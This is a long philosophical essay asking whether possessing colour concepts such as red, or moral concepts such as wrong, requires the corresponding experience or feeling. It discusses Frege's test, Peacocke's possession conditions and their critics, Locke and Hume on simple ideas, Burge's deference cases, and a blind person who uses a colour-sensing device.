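# Does having a colour concept or a moral concept require having the experience?

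## What does it mean to say that a concept requires an experience?

Philosophers have long argued over whether some thoughts are open only to people who have had certain experiences. Colour is the standard case. A person blind from birth can learn that ripe tomatoes are red and that a red light means stop, but many philosophers deny that this person thinks of red as sighted people do. Some similarly claim that someone who has never felt guilt or indignation may know which acts other people condemn without fully having the moral concept of wrong. Both claims are about concepts and are easy to misread without definitions.

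### Words, concepts and properties

The morning star and the evening star are both the planet Venus. Before astronomers discovered this, an observer could believe that the morning star was visible on a given day and doubt that the evening star was, without any error in reasoning. The German logician Gottlob Frege concluded from such cases that if a rational person can accept one thought and doubt another, the thoughts are different, even when both ascribe the same feature to the same thing. The part that differs is a *concept*, a way of thinking of something. Umeå University's *Thought and experience*, which describes a research project that ran from 2007 to 2010, gives the example of a person who does not know that Motown is Detroit, and so can believe that Motown is an American city and doubt that Detroit is one.

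The same point applies to the features of objects, which philosophers call *properties*. Redness is a property of tomatoes and fire engines. We can think of it in terms of how it looks or as the colour of the light that stops traffic. A child who has never seen a traffic light can think of it in the first way without thinking of it in the second, so these are two concepts of one property. Concepts also differ from words. A bilingual speaker may use "red" and "rouge" to express the same concept, and two people who both say "red" may be expressing different concepts.

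On Frege's way of counting concepts, there are several ways of thinking about red, and the claim that a concept of red requires experience means that at least one of them is unavailable to people who have never seen red. Some philosophers reject this way of counting and hold that concepts differ only when they are about different things. There would then be a single concept of red, and saying that it requires experience would imply that blind people cannot think about red at all. Few would want to defend that, so the more modest Fregean claim is the one worth discussing.

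### Having a concept, and using the word for it

To have a concept is, roughly, to be able to think thoughts that involve it. A *possession condition* specifies what a thinker must be disposed to do in thought to have a particular concept. For example, the philosopher Christopher Peacocke proposed a condition for the concept red that requires a readiness to judge things red because of how they look.

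A well-known argument suggests that using a word correctly is not enough for having the concept it ordinarily expresses. In the example, a woman has seen only black, white and grey but has learned the words "red" and "blue" from other people and uses them without mistakes. When someone hands her a sheet of red paper, she can form a concept of its colour (call it R) and still wonder whether R is red or blue. By Frege's test, R is therefore not the concept she had been expressing with the word "red". If R is the concept sighted people ordinarily express with that word, she had been using it correctly without having their concept.

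The argument is weaker than it looks, or at least incomplete. Umeå University's project description points out that the woman could reason part of the way to the answer. At dusk, red is harder to tell from black than from white, while yellow is harder to tell from white than from black. If she knows this, she can look at the paper, judge that it would fade towards black in poor light, and conclude that it is not yellow. With enough facts of this kind, she might identify the colour at first sight. Whether her old and new concepts would then count as the same depends on how fine a distinction Frege's test draws. In some cases, Frege was willing to separate two thoughts even though no ideally rational person could accept one while doubting the other, such as the thought that 4 = 4 and the thought that 2 + 2 = 4. A test that draws such fine distinctions would keep R separate, but anyone who relies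 on it needs to justify drawing them. In any case, even with the facts about dusk, she has to work out what colour the paper is, whereas a sighted person just sees it.

### Acquiring a concept and grasping it

The claim that you need the experience to have the concept can mean two things. *Observational Concepts and Experience* (Ivanov, 2016), a doctoral thesis at Warwick, separates them, following the philosopher Quassim Cassam. One is that people acquire the concept on the basis of experience. The other is that the experience is part of what grasping the concept requires. The two are compatible, and people often slide from the first to the second.

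A comparison with language shows how the first could be true without the second. Every competent speaker of Japanese has had some contact with the language, because people do not learn it any other way. But that contact is how they got the ability, not part of the ability itself. A freak accident that rearranged someone's brain in the right way could in principle produce a speaker who had never heard a word of Japanese. If colour concepts are like that, experience is the usual way to acquire them but is not part of having them.

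The claim about grasp could also be true without the claim about acquisition. Some philosophers, including John McDowell, think that perceptual experience already involves using concepts, so that to see a tomato as red is to use the concept red. In that case nobody could get the concept from the experience, because the experience would presuppose it, but it might still be true that nobody grasps the concept without having such experiences. Ivanov thinks the claim about grasp is more fundamental, and doubts that the claim about acquisition is very plausible on its own.

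A science-fiction case tests the claim that having a colour concept requires having the experience. Mary, a character invented by the philosopher Frank Jackson, grows up in a black-and-white room and learns everything about colour that books and lectures can teach. Suppose surgeons now put her brain into exactly the state it would have reached had she seen colours, without showing her any. She could then name colours on sight as well as anyone. If she has the concept red, then not every possible thinker needs a past experience of red to have it. Human beings might still need one, given how human psychology works. A claim about what it takes to grasp the concept could also still be true, provided it concerns what the thinker is now disposed to do when she sees something red and doesn't require her to have seen red before.

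However, the thought experiment mostly shows what each side already believed. As Umeå University's text observes, a philosopher with independent grounds for the stronger claim can still deny that the altered Mary has the concept. Donald Davidson similarly argued that a perfect copy of himself could not think about his friends, because it would never have had the right connection with them.

This debate stems from a disagreement about what concepts are. A view common in cognitive science, which Ivanov calls the tracking view, treats a basic concept as something like a labelled file in the mind. The file is about red if red things normally cause the thinker to open it. Experience then seems unnecessary, since a system could sort red things from green ones and store information about each without it. Blindsight illustrates this possibility. Some people with damage to the visual part of the brain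 take in information about things they do not consciously see, and that information guides their beliefs. Ivanov replies that having a colour concept also involves knowing something substantial about which property it picks out, and that conscious experience supplies this knowledge. A defender of the tracking view will ask why the ability to sort reliably does not already count as enough knowledge. The same dispute arises for moral concepts.

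### From scarlet to virtue

The English philosopher John Locke told the most famous story on the subject at the end of the seventeenth century. A studious blind man, who had long tried to understand visible things with the help of books and friends, announced that he now understood what "scarlet" meant. When a friend asked him what it was, he said it was like the sound of a trumpet.

Locke explained the failure by arguing that a definition conveys a complex idea by listing its parts, and the idea of scarlet has no parts to list. A good description could therefore give the idea of a rainbow to someone who knew all the colours but had never seen a rainbow. It could also give a blind man the idea of a statue, since he knows shapes by touch, but no description could give him the idea of scarlet. In the terms above, this is a claim about acquisition. The story also proves less than people often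 think. The blind man answered poorly, but he was trying to say what scarlet is like, which is very hard. If he had said that scarlet is a bright red, people would have accepted his answer.

Locke thought that murder, adultery and sacrilege, unlike scarlet, are complex ideas that people put together for themselves, as legislators do when they forbid an act that nobody has yet committed. A definition can convey such an idea to anyone who already has the simpler ideas that make it up. On this view, moral concepts would be unlike colour concepts, unless one of those parts turned out to be a simple idea that only feeling can supply.

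Francis Hutcheson, writing in Dublin in the 1720s, argued that people have a *moral sense*, a disposition to receive ideas of approval or condemnation when they observe an action, before they consider what they stand to gain or lose. His evidence came from pairs of cases with equal benefits or equal harms. If two men do someone the same service, one out of goodwill and the other out of self-interest, the beneficiary feels differently about them. A blow from a neighbour and a blow from a falling beam may do the same damage, but only the neighbour provokes resentment. Hutcheson added that a bribe can get a man to betray a benefactor but not to approve of doing so.

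These cases make it hard to believe that moral approval is a calculation of advantage. They do not show that it is a feeling, because an unemotional observer could also tell goodwill from self-interest. Hutcheson got further with two premises from the discussion of the senses. He thought that approval and condemnation are probably simple ideas, and that no definition can convey a simple idea to someone who lacks the sense for it. He came close to describing a moral counterpart of Locke's blind man when he attacked the theory that cunning rulers had used statues and speeches to teach selfish people to admire public spirit. Hutcheson replied that a person whose only notion of good was his own advantage could not learn from a statue to see goodness in what was greatly to his disadvantage.

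David Hume, a Scottish philosopher of the next generation, made the point about simple ideas a rule for the whole mind. In *Of the Origin of our Ideas*, the opening section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, he divided the contents of the mind into impressions, which are lively, and ideas, which are their faint copies in thought. He claimed that every simple idea derives from an impression that resembles it. As evidence, he said that we give a child the idea of scarlet by showing the child something scarlet, and that people born blind have no idea of colour. He allowed one exception, which was that someone who had seen every shade of blue but one, and who saw the others laid out in order, could probably imagine the missing shade. Hume thought this case too unusual to justify changing the rule. The exception also disappears if only a handful of colours count as simple and the missing shade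 counts as a mixture.

Hume counted passions and emotions among the impressions, and this matters for morality. In *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1910 edition) he drew the consequence that a man of mild manners can form no idea of "inveterate revenge or cruelty", and that a selfish heart does not easily conceive the heights of friendship. These examples concern what it is like to be vengeful or generous, and the mild man may still be good at condemning cruelty. Hume dealt with condemnation in the *Treatise*, where *Moral distinctions deriv'd from a moral sense* says that morality is "more properly felt than judg'd of", and that to have a sense of virtue is simply to feel "a satisfaction of a particular kind" on contemplating someone's character. The kind matters because good wine also gives satisfaction, but not the moral kind. The moral feeling arises only when one considers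 a character in general, setting aside one's own interests, which is how a person can come to respect an enemy. Hume also denied that people infer that a character is virtuous from the fact that it pleases them. He thought that in feeling the pleasure they already feel that the character is virtuous, as they do with beauty and tastes.

Hume had little evidence for the rule as it applies to passions and moral sentiments, and he partly admitted this. He could cite blind and deaf people to support his claims about colours and sounds, but he knew of few or no people who entirely lacked a passion natural to humans. In the *Treatise* he denied that any nation or person had ever been wholly without moral sentiments, so he had no one without them whose understanding of "wrong" he could examine.

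### Feeling and forecasting

The experiences at issue in the moral case are called *affect*, meaning positive or negative emotions and feelings such as disgust, guilt or indignation. Seeing a red wall is an experience but need not involve affect. The claim that the concept of wrong requires affect therefore goes further than the claim that the concept of red requires an experience, and an argument that works for colour may not work for morals.

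Hume could find nobody who lacked moral feelings, but it is now easy to describe something that uses moral words without relying on such feelings. A *reaction predictor* is an AI system that labels cases by forecasting how people would react to them. Given a description of a man who reads his friend's diary, it might estimate how many people would object, and label the act "wrong" if the number is high. Hutcheson remarked that someone who tastes a pleasant fruit is conscious of the pleasure, whereas an onlooker only forms the opinion that the taster is enjoying it. He drew the contrast for a different purpose, but a reaction predictor is in the onlooker's position, even if its forecasts are very accurate. A person could also use moral words this way, by learning what outrages the neighbours without ever feeling outrage.

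Locke's blind man gave a wrong answer as soon as his friend asked him what scarlet was. Someone who never feels indignation might answer every such question about "wrong" correctly, yet the comparison with colour would still suggest that they lacked something. If "wrong" is related to indignation as "red" is related to how red things look, what does this person lack?

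## What must a thinker do to have the concept red, on Peacocke's account?

Peacocke gave the most detailed answer for colour in *A Study of Concepts* (1992). On his account, a person who knows about red only from other people lacks a disposition to judge things red on the basis of how they appear in her visual field. He reached this conclusion in several steps, and critics have objected to almost all of them.

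### Telling concepts apart

Peacocke starts from the test that Frege applied to the morning star and the evening star. Ludwig (1994) quotes Peacocke's version in *Blueprint for a Science of Mind*, a critical review of Peacocke's book. C and D are different concepts if two complete thoughts differ only in that one contains C where the other contains D, and only one of the thoughts could tell somebody something new.

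Ludwig complains that Peacocke never says what makes a thought potentially informative, although the test depends on it. He suggests that a thought is uninformative if nobody could entertain it without recognising that it is true. The thought that red things are red is uninformative in this sense, but someone could entertain the thought that red things are the colour of stop lights without recognising that it is true.

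Fodor, in *Unpacking a dog*, another review of the book, doubts that the test works. He imagines a man who does not know that "flammable" and "inflammable" mean the same thing. It would be news to him that flammable things are inflammable. But the words are synonyms, so if concepts are what words mean, there is only one concept here and the test gives two. A natural reply is that the man was ignorant about a word. Ludwig similarly says that a sentence can be informative because of what we associate with its signs, whereas a thought has no signs. Fodor considers limiting the test to people who fully understand both words, but he objects that this relies on sameness of meaning, which nobody has yet explained.

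### The form of a possession condition

Peacocke next introduces the Principle of Dependence, which holds that a correct account of what it takes to grasp a concept determines everything about the concept's nature. On this principle, a complete account of what it takes to grasp the concept red is also a complete account of what that concept is.

Fodor thinks this gets things backwards. He suggests that Descartes or Hume would have identified a concept by saying what it is a concept of. On that view, having the concept dog means being able to think about dogs, and the real question is how anything in the mind comes to represent dogs. This is close to the tracking view. Fodor complains that Peacocke barely argues for the principle, and a reader who shares Fodor's starting point has little reason to accept its consequences.

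Given the principle, an account of any concept F can take a standard form: F is the unique concept C such that a thinker has C if and only if she meets conditions A(C). C works like the unknown in an equation. The conditions describe a role in someone's thinking, and F is the concept with that role.

Peacocke also bars such accounts from using "red" to describe what the thinker believes, wants or wonders, to keep them from being empty. Saying that a person has the concept red if she can believe that tomatoes are red would be true but useless, since only someone who already has the concept can believe this. An account may still use "red" to describe the world around her, for instance to say which objects she responds to. Peacocke is trying to explain what it is to have the concept without assuming that the thinker has it, not to define red in terms of something else.

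Ludwig notices a tension between this restriction and Peacocke's view that people can think with a concept they only partly grasp, by relying on others who grasp it fully. If so, we can credit someone with a belief about red without implying that she fully has the concept, which removes the reason for the restriction. Ludwig thinks Peacocke could give up the claim about partial grasp without losing anything else in his account.

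### Working through "and"

Peacocke's simplest example is the concept that "and" expresses. A thinker has this concept if there is a unique concept C of hers for which she finds the following steps primitively compelling, and finds them so because of their form:

- from the two premises p and q, to p C q
- from p C q, to p
- from p C q, to q

A step is *primitively compelling* for a thinker if she finds it compelling, but not because she has inferred it from something else, and if she can have the concept without treating the step as needing further support. Most compelling steps don't meet these conditions. Someone who moves from "it is a whale" to "it is a mammal" may be sure of the step, but she is relying on biology and would give it up if biologists changed their minds. If she moves from "it is raining and it is cold" to "it is cold", she has nothing comparable to check.

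These three steps also settle what the concept refers to. Peacocke takes the reference of "and" to be a truth function, a rule that determines whether a compound thought is true from whether its parts are true. He says it is the truth function on which the three steps never lead from truth to falsehood. For the step from p and q to p C q to meet this condition, p C q must be true when both parts are true. For the steps from p C q to p and to q to meet it, p C q must be false whenever either part is false. These requirements cover all four combinations of truth and falsity, so exactly one truth function satisfies them. If the thinker accepted only the first step, the concept could just as well be "or", because "p or q" is also true when both parts are true.

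Ludwig objects that Peacocke's account of primitive compellingness explains "primitively" but not "compelling". He also argues that to find a step compelling because of its form, a thinker seems to need to recognise the form. She would then already need concepts of the same general kind as the one at issue, such as the concept of two thoughts joined together. If she does not need to recognise the form, Ludwig says, it is unclear what finding the step compelling amounts to. This may be less mysterious than he suggests, since children respond to the grammar of their language long before they can recognise a noun as a noun.

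### The condition for red

Those three steps specify what it takes to have the concept "and", but no set of inferences could do the same for red, because a person could make inferences about red without any idea of what it looks like. Peacocke's condition for red, which begins on page 7 of the book, therefore includes experience. One clause covers things the thinker sees, and another covers everything else.

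The perceptual clause concerns things that the thinker can see and pick out in thought as "that". Suppose her experience presents such a thing in a red′ region of her visual field, and she takes the viewing conditions to be normal and her eyesight to be working properly. She must then be disposed to believe that the thing is C, and to believe it for the reason that her experience presents the thing in this way.

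The clause for unseen things covers anything a thinker thinks of without seeing it, such as the tomatoes in a closed cupboard. She must be disposed to believe that such a thing is C when she takes it to have the physical property, if there is one, that gives objects the power to cause the experiences described in the perceptual clause. Red is the concept C that a thinker has when she meets both clauses. Peacocke uses the same pattern for the concept square, with one clause for seeing square things and one for judging that things are square in other circumstances.

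When someone looks at a ripe tomato in daylight, the tomato looks red to her, and the part of her visual field in which it appears has a certain felt quality, which Peacocke calls red′ ("red-prime"). Red′ is a property of that region of the visual field, while redness is a property of the tomato. Similarly, in a painting of a barn, a patch of paint can be three inches wide although the barn is not. The thinker does not need to have the concept red′ or to have heard of visual fields. It is enough that she has experiences with this quality and responds to them.

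The clause requires a response only when the thinker takes conditions to be normal. A white plate under a red lamp may appear in a red′ region, but a diner who knows about the lamp has no reason to judge the plate red. Conversely, a red thing under yellowish light may appear in an orange′ region and still look red. The clause requires no particular judgment in either case.

The requirement about reasons excludes some people who can reliably identify red things. Someone who has never seen colour could carry a device that buzzes when she points it at something red, and become as reliable as anyone at saying which things are red. But she would believe that a tomato is red because the device buzzed, so she would not meet the perceptual clause. A person with blindsight who guessed colours correctly would not meet it either. Unlike a defender of the tracking view, Peacocke can say that these people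 lack the concept, but only because his condition includes the reason for the judgment.

Ludwig notes that Peacocke states this condition in terms of dispositions and does not use the phrase "primitively compelling". The step from experience to judgment still resembles the steps for "and", because a sighted person does not normally infer the judgment from anything else. Philosophers who extend the account to the concept disgusting replace the red′ experience with an emotion.

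A person without colour vision could come close to meeting the clause for unseen things. She may know that ripe tomatoes reflect mostly long-wavelength light, that this makes them look a certain way to other people, and that the tomatoes in the cupboard are ripe. She can then judge that they are red on the same grounds as a sighted person who hasn't opened the cupboard. But she does not meet the perceptual clause, because none of her experiences presents anything in a red′ region. The surgically altered Mary could meet it before she has seen a tomato, since she is disposed to judge a tomato red if it appears in a red′ region of her visual field.

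### From the condition to the property

Peacocke explains what red refers to with the same general rule he used for "and", which is that a concept refers to whatever makes the belief-forming practices in its possession condition correct. For red, this should be a property that things have when they appear in red′ regions, the conditions really are normal and the viewer's eyes really are working. Unseen tomatoes have it if they share the relevant physical property. A diner who mistakes the red lamp for daylight will judge the plate red, but her judgment doesn't show that the plate has the property, because she was wrong about the light.

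Ludwig thinks that Peacocke asks too much when he requires the practices to be correct, because an experience can be a good reason for a belief without guaranteeing that the belief is true. He would require only that the practices be rational. His more serious objection is that the method works only if there is just one way of assigning references to someone's concepts that makes her practices correct. With "and", we can check this by going through the four cases. Ludwig finds it extremely implausible in general and says that Peacocke gives no argument for it. One might worry about red, for instance, because the concept could refer either to a thing's disposition to cause red′ experiences or to the physical feature of its surface that gives it this disposition. Tomatoes have both, and what people ordinarily say about tomatoes would be equally true either way.

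Peacocke also holds that to meet the possession condition for a concept is to know what it is for something to be the concept's reference. If he is right, he has an answer to Ivanov's complaint that a reliable sorter might know nothing substantial about which property a colour concept picks out. A person who meets the perceptual clause would have this knowledge, and it would consist in her disposition to judge as she does. Ludwig is sceptical of this too, because it would explain knowledge in terms of things that are not knowledge, and he seriously doubts that this can be done.

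### Red and looking red

Peacocke introduced red′ to avoid circularity. It would have been simpler to say that a person has the concept red if she is disposed to judge things red when they look red to her. But on a common view, for a tomato to look red is for one's experience to represent it as red, so this simpler account would rely on the very concept it is meant to explain.

In *Colour as a Secondary Quality* (1989), Boghossian and Velleman argued that the circle is harmful if we also say that redness is a disposition to look red and that people see this disposition when they see a tomato as red. Not every circle is harmful. It is true that courage is a disposition to act courageously, although this won't teach anyone what courage is. Similarly, we can say that Sam is the father of Sam's children, but not that Sam is the father of Sam's father, because nobody can be his own grandfather.

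They claim that looking red would be like this second description of Sam. If the tomato looks red, it looks disposed to look red. To look disposed to look red, as opposed to disposed to look blue, it must look disposed to look disposed to look red, and so on without end. The tomato never simply looks one colour and not another. So if the definition were true, nobody could see what colour anything was, which is a further problem besides its failure to teach us what red is.

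Peacocke (1984), in *Colour concepts and colour experience*, had already proposed a way to define red without circularity. On this definition, a thing is red if it is disposed to appear in red′ regions of the visual field in standard conditions. Red′ is a quality of the visual field, distinct from the redness of objects, so the definition doesn't mention red.

On Peacocke's account, a philosopher needs the concept red′ to state what it is to have the concept red, but the thinker he is describing does not need red′. One could object that we understand red′ only because we already understand red, since we usually explain red′ by mentioning tomatoes. In *Colour experience*, a defence of Peacocke, Feijó and Stein (2017) cite a passage in which he said that he was concerned with priority in definition, and that one concept is prior to another if we can use it to define the other in an illuminating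 way. He wanted to illuminate what it is to have the concept of being red, so it would not matter if nobody could learn the concept red′ without first having the concept red.

Smith (1986), in *Peacocke on red and red′*, replied that both of Peacocke's attempts to show this fail. He granted that red′ can be used to construct a concept that gives what Peacocke called the constitutive role of red, but he denied that this is enough for a definition by Peacocke's own standard. The original dilemma would then remain, and Smith suggested that perhaps we should stop trying to define concepts like red. His criticism seems to count for less against the 1992 book, where Peacocke says what it takes to have the concept but does not claim to reduce the concept to anything else. A correct description of its role may therefore be all he needs.

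Boghossian and Velleman agree with Peacocke that the visual field has qualities of its own. Someone who has just been photographed with a flash may see a red spot in front of the photographer's face without believing, or even having the impression, that anything is there. Anyone who presses gently on one eyeball can see a line of print twice, although the page does not seem to have two lines on it. We cannot fully describe these experiences by saying how they represent the world, so Boghossian and Velleman think we must also mention features of the visual field.

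Boghossian and Velleman think, however, that once Peacocke has admitted red′, he can't go on saying that tomatoes look disposed to produce it. In ordinary vision, the qualities we are aware of seem to belong to the things we see. If red′ belonged only to the visual field and the tomato looked merely disposed to cause it, red′ would seem separate from the tomato or seem to lie over it like a veil, and no one sees it that way. They say that Peacocke's description fits pain much better. When a pin pricks my finger, I feel the pain in my finger, not as a quality of the pin, and I take the pin to be the sort of thing that causes pain. They add that when someone turns on a light in a dark room, the light seems to reveal the colours of things. If colours looked like dispositions, the light would seem to switch them on.

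Feijó and Stein reply that Peacocke was explaining the concept red through an experience we can all have, and was not looking for an ultimate foundation for colour in the mind or in the world. This does not really answer the point about how tomatoes look, but much of the 1992 account could still hold even if that point is right. The perceptual clause specifies when a person must be disposed to judge that something is red, and she can meet it whether or not tomatoes look to her like bundles of dispositions.

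The objection is more serious for Peacocke's account of reference. Boghossian and Velleman conclude that visual experience represents tomatoes as having a quality that no tomato has, so our experience of colour is systematically mistaken. Peacocke determines what the concept red refers to by asking what would make our colour judgments correct. If Boghossian and Velleman are right, and those judgments simply endorse our visual experience, there may be nothing that makes them correct.

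### Experts who refuse the step

Peacocke and others think that to have certain concepts, or to understand certain words, a person must accept particular beliefs or inferences. In 2007, Timothy Williamson made a more general objection, arguing that an expert could reject any such belief or inference and still understand the words perfectly well.

His examples include two philosophers who do not accept that every vixen is a vixen. One thinks that "every vixen" implies that there are vixens, and a conspiracy theory has convinced him that there are none. The other has a theory of vagueness on which borderline vixens keep the sentence from being true. Both publish on the logic of "every" and insist that they use the word in its ordinary sense. Their views are odd, but it is hard to believe that they don't understand such a common word.

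One real case is the logician Vann McGee, who in 1985 published an argument against modus ponens, the step from "if p then q" and "p" to "q". In his example, set shortly before the 1980 American presidential election, the Republican Ronald Reagan was well ahead of the Democrat Jimmy Carter, and another Republican, John Anderson, was a distant third. People had good reason to believe that a Republican would win, and that if a Republican won, then if it was not Reagan, it would be Anderson. But they had no reason to believe that if Reagan did not win, Anderson would, since Carter was far more likely to. McGee may have been wrong about what this shows, but he obviously knew what "if" means.

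Fodor had raised a related problem in his review. People who have the concept dog can do many things that others cannot, such as inferring that a dog bath is a bath for dogs. Most of these abilities have nothing to do with what makes dog the concept it is, and Fodor sees no way to identify the ones that do. Even the inference from "dog" to "animal" could fail if dogs turned out to be Martian robots. He also denies that there are perceptual judgments everyone with the concept must be able to make, since someone can always fail to recognise a dog in front of them.

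When the objection is applied to red, Boghossian and Velleman are an obvious example. They think that, strictly speaking, tomatoes do not have the colour they appear to have. They are happy to call tomatoes red by convention, but they might decline to judge that a tomato really is red, even in perfect light. It would be absurd to conclude that they lack the concept red.

Peacocke's best reply is that his condition concerns dispositions, and people can have a disposition that something else keeps in check. A glass wrapped in foam is still fragile. Boghossian and Velleman are presumably as inclined as everyone else to judge that the tomato is red, and their theory keeps them from doing so. Someone who has never seen colour has no such inclination, and the perceptual clause is meant to capture this difference. But unless we can say independently when a theory is merely holding a disposition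 back, we could use the same excuse for anyone who fails to make the required judgment.

Others argue that Williamson's examples prove less than he claims. *Are There Understanding-Assent Links?* concedes that understanding a word does not require accepting any particular sentence, but rejects his conclusion that what people believe places no limits on which concepts they have. The philosophers with strange views about "every" agree with everyone else about many ordinary uses of the word. If they disagreed about all of them, we would have trouble saying that they understood the word. *Is Understanding Epistemic in Nature?* argues that Williamson defeats only the most demanding of three kinds of theory that tie grasping a concept to knowledge or justification.

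These replies defend the general idea that having a concept depends on how one thinks, but not the claim that one particular response is indispensable, which is the claim that matters for red. A person who has never seen colour shares a huge number of beliefs about red with everyone else. If broad agreement is enough, she may have the concept. To exclude her, Peacocke has to show that the response to red′ experiences matters in a way that the other beliefs do not.

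### The 2008 revision

Peacocke changed his account in *Truly Understood* (2008). His 1992 book described the steps that a person with a given concept must find compelling, but it left open why those steps go with that concept. On the new view, as Witmer (2009) explains in a review of the 2008 book, each concept has a rule that determines what the concept refers to. Someone who grasps the concept knows this rule, though usually only tacitly, and Peacocke calls such tacit knowledge an implicit conception. The rule helps explain why certain judgments and inferences are reasonable for anyone who has the concept.

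One reason for the change is that people can recognise the validity of principles they have never considered. For example, someone who has used the word "or" for years can work out, when first asked, that "p or q" is false only when both parts are false. Peacocke thinks we can explain this only if her understanding already contained some knowledge that guided her.

This change requires Peacocke to drop the 1992 restriction, because a possession condition that attributes tacit knowledge about red to the thinker has to use "red" to describe what she knows. He accepts this, and argues that such accounts can still be informative. A reader who has the concept can use it to imagine what someone with the tacit knowledge would judge in various situations, and then check whether the account is right about those judgements.

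Witmer agrees but thinks Peacocke understates how much he has given up. The earlier project was meant to explain what makes it the case that a person has a concept. On the later account, to have a concept is to know its rule tacitly, and nobody can know the rule tacitly without having the concept. Peacocke suggests that psychology might identify the unconscious states that underlie such knowledge. Witmer replies that this would explain how people meet the requirement, but not what the requirement is. *Posséder un concept selon Peacocke* questions whether primitively compelling steps or implicit conceptions correspond to anything in human psychology.

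It is unclear whether the new account still requires experience. Peacocke's rule for the concept oval is that for a thing to be oval is for it to have the same shape as things of *this* sort, where "this sort" expresses an ability to recognise oval things when one perceives them. A similar rule for red would be that for a thing to be red is for it to have the same colour as things of *this* sort. Nobody could grasp this rule without being able to recognise red things by sight, so people who have never seen colour would still be excluded, but only because the rule mentions recognition. Witmer observes that Peacocke sets no general limits on the form rules of reference can take, and that having some concepts may require only tacit knowledge of the rule. If the rule for red mentioned only a physical property of surfaces, a blind physicist might know it as well as anyone.

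## Does someone who has never seen colour lack the concept red?

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith, who also wrote the 1986 criticism of red′, described someone blind from birth who has always worn a device that lets them feel through their skin which things are red. They call the same things red as sighted people do, and the same property of those things explains why. Smith thought the case left open what colour concepts require. He argued that citing the person's reliability is not enough to settle the question, because people who disagree about whether the person has the concept red can all agree that the person is reliable.

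Like the person with the buzzing device, she does not meet Peacocke's condition, so she may lack the concept red. Alternatively, she might have it in the way that people have concepts they only half understand, by relying on others, or she might have a different concept of the same property. Peacocke's condition may also be wrong, and she may have exactly the concept her neighbours have.

### Why she might lack the concept

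Locke would have said someone who has never seen colour has no idea of red. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Molyneux's Problem* explains, he thought we can get the ideas of shape and motion through a combination of senses, but the idea of colour only through sight.

The device seems to let its user detect red by touch too, but not in the way that people feel shape. Someone who runs a finger round the rim of a plate feels that the plate is round. The device user feels a tingle on her arm, and the same tingle would have meant green if the device had been wired differently. A follower of Locke can therefore say that she learns from the device which things are red, but nothing about what red is.

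Umeå University's project description mentions another argument for this verdict. People who have never seen colour seem to be at some intellectual disadvantage, however much they have read, and the best explanation may be that they lack a concept that others have. For example, Knut Nordby, a Norwegian vision scientist who had no colour vision, wrote in a 1990 personal account that he knew the physics of colour and the physiology of colour vision, and had learned from the history of art what colours have meant to people. He said that none of this had given him an understanding of what colours are really like.

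Nordby's testimony is better evidence than Locke's story about scarlet and the trumpet, because Nordby was an expert, but it doesn't show that he lacked a concept. He may have had every concept his colleagues had and lacked only the experience. He could evidently think about colours, since he said that he did not understand them. At most, then, he lacked one way of thinking about them. A researcher at Umeå University started from the hypothesis that the argument from deprivation is not a good enough reason to believe even that he lacked this.

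### Relying on people who can see

In 1979, the American philosopher Tyler Burge described a man who has had arthritis for years and knows a good deal about it, including that he has it in his wrists and fingers and that it is better to have arthritis than liver cancer. He tells his doctor he is afraid it has spread to his thigh. The doctor says it can't have, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The patient accepts this and asks what is wrong with his thigh.

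We would naturally say that the patient believed he had arthritis in his thigh and was mistaken. If so, he was thinking with the concept arthritis although he partly misunderstood it. Burge then imagined the same man, with the same body and history, in a community where doctors use the word "arthritis" for a wider range of ailments, including the one in his thigh. There his belief would have been true, so it would have been a different belief. Burge concluded that the concepts a person thinks with depend partly on the people around him.

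Peacocke also accepts partial grasp, so he can say that the device user has *deferential possession* of the concept red. She can think with the concept by relying on people who meet every part of his condition, but she lacks *full possession* because she does not meet every part herself.

This seems a good description of most blind people, who have no such device. Medical Xpress (2019) quotes a researcher who says that blind people learn about red the way the rest of us learn about quarks or justice, from verbal descriptions and hearing the words in use. The comparison with quarks is only partly right, because blind people learn about red from people who have seen it, whereas nobody has ever seen a quark.

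The description fits the device user less well. Burge's patient had a false belief that his doctor corrected in one sentence, whereas the device user may have no false beliefs about red, and no sentence would give her what she is missing. She also has less need to rely on others. If a neighbour calls a white plate red because it is under a red lamp, a device that responds only to the plate's surface will not make her arm tingle, and she would be right to trust the device over the neighbour.

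She still depends on sighted people, though less directly. Suppose her arm tingles for a shade of orange that nobody with normal sight would call red. She would presumably conclude that the device was faulty. She can overrule one sighted person, but not all of them. However, a sighted person can't overrule everyone else about a shade either, and we don't say that she has the concept red only deferentially.

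### The same colour by another route

If the device user isn't deferring to anyone, she may fully grasp a concept of her own. She thinks of red as the colour that feels a certain way through the device, while her neighbours think of it as the colour that looks a certain way. These are two concepts by Frege's test, since someone who had both could wonder whether they pick out the same colour.

Brain imaging suggests that blind and sighted people process thoughts about colour differently. *How do blind people who've never seen colour, think about colour?* (Young, 2019) describes a study of 12 people blind from birth and 14 sighted people. The sighted group represented sensory concepts such as red in different brain regions from abstract concepts such as justice. The blind group represented red in the same region as abstract concepts. This does not show that the two groups have different concepts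 of red, because two people's brains could represent the same concept in different places.

On the tracking view, which Ivanov associates with Fodor, the device user has the same concept as everyone else, because having a concept is just having the right mental file. A tomato activates her file on red through her skin and her neighbour's through his eyes, but the route is not part of the concept. Her file also doesn't seem to be about the tingle, because she would say the device was broken if her arm started to tingle whenever she pointed at grass.

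Prosser (2001), in *The Dynamics and Communication of Concepts*, reaches a similar conclusion, although he accepts Frege's test. He distinguishes the way a person thinks of a thing from how she identifies it. He argues that someone can keep a concept while her means of identifying the thing change, and that two people can share a concept even if they identify the thing by different means.

Applying this to colour raises an awkward question for Peacocke. Suppose the neighbour loses his sight at forty and buys the same device. He then relies on its tingle to judge that tomatoes are red, but it would be strange to say that he lost the concept red along with his sight. If he and the device user now identify red things in the same way, why should only he have the concept? Peacocke can answer that the neighbour still has a disposition she lacks. If he regained his sight, he would judge tomatoes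 red by looking, without learning which colour was which. This is a reasonable answer, but it means the difference between them is a disposition he may never use again.

Critics of the tracking view can appeal to another of Burge's cases. In *Motivational Internalism and the Challenge of Amoralism*, Bromwich uses it to argue that people can apply a concept reliably without understanding it. A man she calls Albert can identify sofas as well as anyone. After some reflection, he decides that they are works of art or religious objects, and that most would collapse if anyone sat on them. He explains away the sofas he has seen people sitting on as exceptions. Bromwich concludes that he does not understand the concept sofa.

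If she is right, the device user's reliability doesn't prove that the user understands the concept red. But a defender of the tracking view can distinguish between understanding a concept and having it. Albert could hardly hold his strange theory about sofas if he were unable to think about sofas. The device user's beliefs about red are much more sensible than his beliefs about sofas, so it would be odd to say that he has the concept sofa but the device user lacks the concept red.

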